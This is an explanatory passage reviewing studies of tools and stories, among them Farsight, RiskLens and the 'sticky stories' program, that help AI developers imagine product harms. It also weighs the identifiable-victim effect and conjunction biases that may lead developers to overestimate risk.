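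The trial involved 42 people at Google. They first spent up to ten minutes listing harms that an email summariser might cause. They then spent up to 25 minutes doing the same for a toxic-comment detector, with help from Farsight, Farsight Lite or a document that combined Microsoft's guidance with an academic list of harms. The researchers assigned 14 people to each aid, largely at random. Finally, all participants listed harms from an article summariser without help.

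People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.0 more. The document made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have tired some people out. If so, the comparison slightly overstates their tool's benefit.

Participants also changed how they looked for harm. Most had started with technical failures, but after using Farsight, more of them started with who would use the product and why. They also thought more often about people other than its users. One participant realised that they had been thinking from an American point of view and had not considered that a government might use such a tool to monitor their phone. Developers can apparently learn to look beyond their own circumstances without meeting the people affected, at least during an experiment.

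Seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four of the study's authors, then helped rate the likelihood and severity of the 989 harms participants had listed. The average ratings did not change significantly after participants used any of the aids. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests participants hadn't lengthened their lists with far-fetched harms.

However, the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, when one participant wrote that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, three raters scored the likelihood of this harm as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a real change. The disagreement also means a developer can't simply learn good risk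 judgement from such experts.

Some participants disliked seeing so many harms without any advice on what to do about them. One warned that "people have an empathy quota" and that the tool might use it up on the wrong things. Wang and colleagues later added links to safety resources.

### Tools since Farsight

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) lists several related tools, including RiskRAG, which draws on past incidents and the documentation of other models. *RiskLens* describes a newer tool that compares a product with 2,034 past incidents, using features such as the technology, setting and intended users, and recommends the five most relevant. In tests, a language model rated its recommendations above those of a simpler method 86 per cent of the time. But the researchers had also trained the tool on a language model's ratings, so the tool and the model that judged it may just share the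 same criteria for relevance.

The tool also scores the likelihood, severity and urgency of a similar failure, and developers can change these scores. After the 21 people who tried it pointed out considerations it had missed, the researchers added 13 features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. The main tests examined how relevant the incidents were and how people reasoned about risk, not whether the likelihood scores were correct.

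Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, used a language model to simulate patients, doctors and a medical AI system, and turned the results into five-sentence stories. In a study with 45 people, those who read the stories spread their answers quite evenly over 17 types of harm. Among those who didn't, 79 per cent of answers concerned privacy or well-being.

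This shows that the stories broadened people's thinking, but if answers were spread evenly across all 17 categories, privacy and well-being together would receive only about 12 per cent of them. If those two account for most of the harm from health apps, people who read no stories had a better sense of proportion. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a wider range of answers isn't necessarily more correct.

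### A named victim or a number

Memorable stories and charity appeals often feature one named person. This is supposed to work because of the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to do more for a particular person than for an unnamed group with the same problem. In a 2007 experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people five dollars to fill in a survey, then invited them to donate some of the money. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14.

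The effect now looks much smaller. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.1, which would put the average person who read about an identified victim above about 54 per cent of those who read about a group. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated parts of the 2007 research with about 1,000 people and found no effect. The donations in their study were hypothetical, so real money might have changed the result.

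It is also uncertain why a named victim would receive more help. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) tested four possible causes and found most support for the share of the people at risk who can be saved. Saving one person out of two seems more worthwhile than saving one out of a million, and a named victim is often the only person in the group at risk. If this explanation is right, an engineer who knows both men's names may still find "2 false confessions in 10,000 reports" unimpressive because 2 is such a small share of 10,000.

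The closest test for AI is an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes how 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or biased facial recognition. Some stories followed one victim and others gave statistics. Every story made people more concerned about AI, but those about one victim raised concern by only 0.06 points more than those with statistics, a tiny difference on any ordinary rating scale.

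Participants found the stories about individuals more vivid, and this statistically accounted for most of the difference in concern. A figure caption in the write-up is probably wrong in stating the opposite, since the text and the analysis agree. The analysis can't establish that vividness caused the concern, since participants may have rated a story as more vivid because it worried them.

The participants were members of the public, and their concern might not have lasted. Even so, a company probably shouldn't expect naming the victim to make developers take a harm much more seriously. Sticky stories had much larger effects on time and effort, but they differed from the baseline stories in several ways at once, and they were about the reader's own work.

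### Listing, estimating and acting

The studies mostly measured the harms developers listed, but a developer can list "false confession" without knowing how often it happens or changing the product.

| Stories or tool | Harms considered | Accuracy of likelihood estimates | Changes at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky stories | more, and more varied | not measured | reported by six people |
| Farsight | more | not measured | not measured |
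| Health-care stories | more varied | not measured | not measured |
| RiskLens | a broader range of risks | not measured | not measured |
| AI-risk stories for the public | not measured | not measured, though concern rose | not measured |

Longer lists of harms are still useful, since the practitioners in the sticky-story study each listed fewer than two before they read anything. Stories may be most useful for a new product, because it has no users to visit or records to check.

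### Could a vivid story make developers overestimate harm?

Sticky stories could easily make developers overestimate the danger of their products. The program deliberately picks surprising and severe cases, and events are often surprising because they are rare. A developer who assumes the two stories she sees are typical will think her product is more dangerous than it is.

Detail can also mislead, because it tends to make a story more believable while making the whole story less likely to come true. Suppose there is an even chance that the software will postpone repairs to David's lift, and that each of four later events in the story has an even chance of following. The chance that all five events happen is about 3 per cent (0.5^5). In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic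 relations the next year. The typical estimate was 0.14 per cent. Others estimated the chance of both such a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Their typical estimate was 0.47 per cent, although both events together can't be more likely than a suspension with or without an invasion.

Splitting a risk into specific harms, as Farsight does, probably raises estimates of that risk too. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students what share of US deaths had various causes.

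| Type of death | Estimated as one category | Sum of estimates for specific causes | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% | about 92% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% | about 8% |

When students considered specific causes of death, their estimates became more accurate for natural deaths but less accurate for accidents, murders and other unnatural deaths. A list of specific harms could likewise correct a developer's underestimate of a risk or worsen an existing overestimate.

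Nahar and colleagues expect people to grow numb if they hear too many dramatic stories, and they warn that unrealistic stories could make responsible AI itself seem irrelevant. They suggest linking stories to real news reports where possible, which would make the stories more credible but not more typical of the harms AI causes.

The simplest protection is to treat a story as a reason to run a test. If an engineer who works on Draft One reads about a false confession, she could run the program on several thousand recordings and count how often it happens. She would still need to meet affected people, or their lawyers, to learn how much damage it does.
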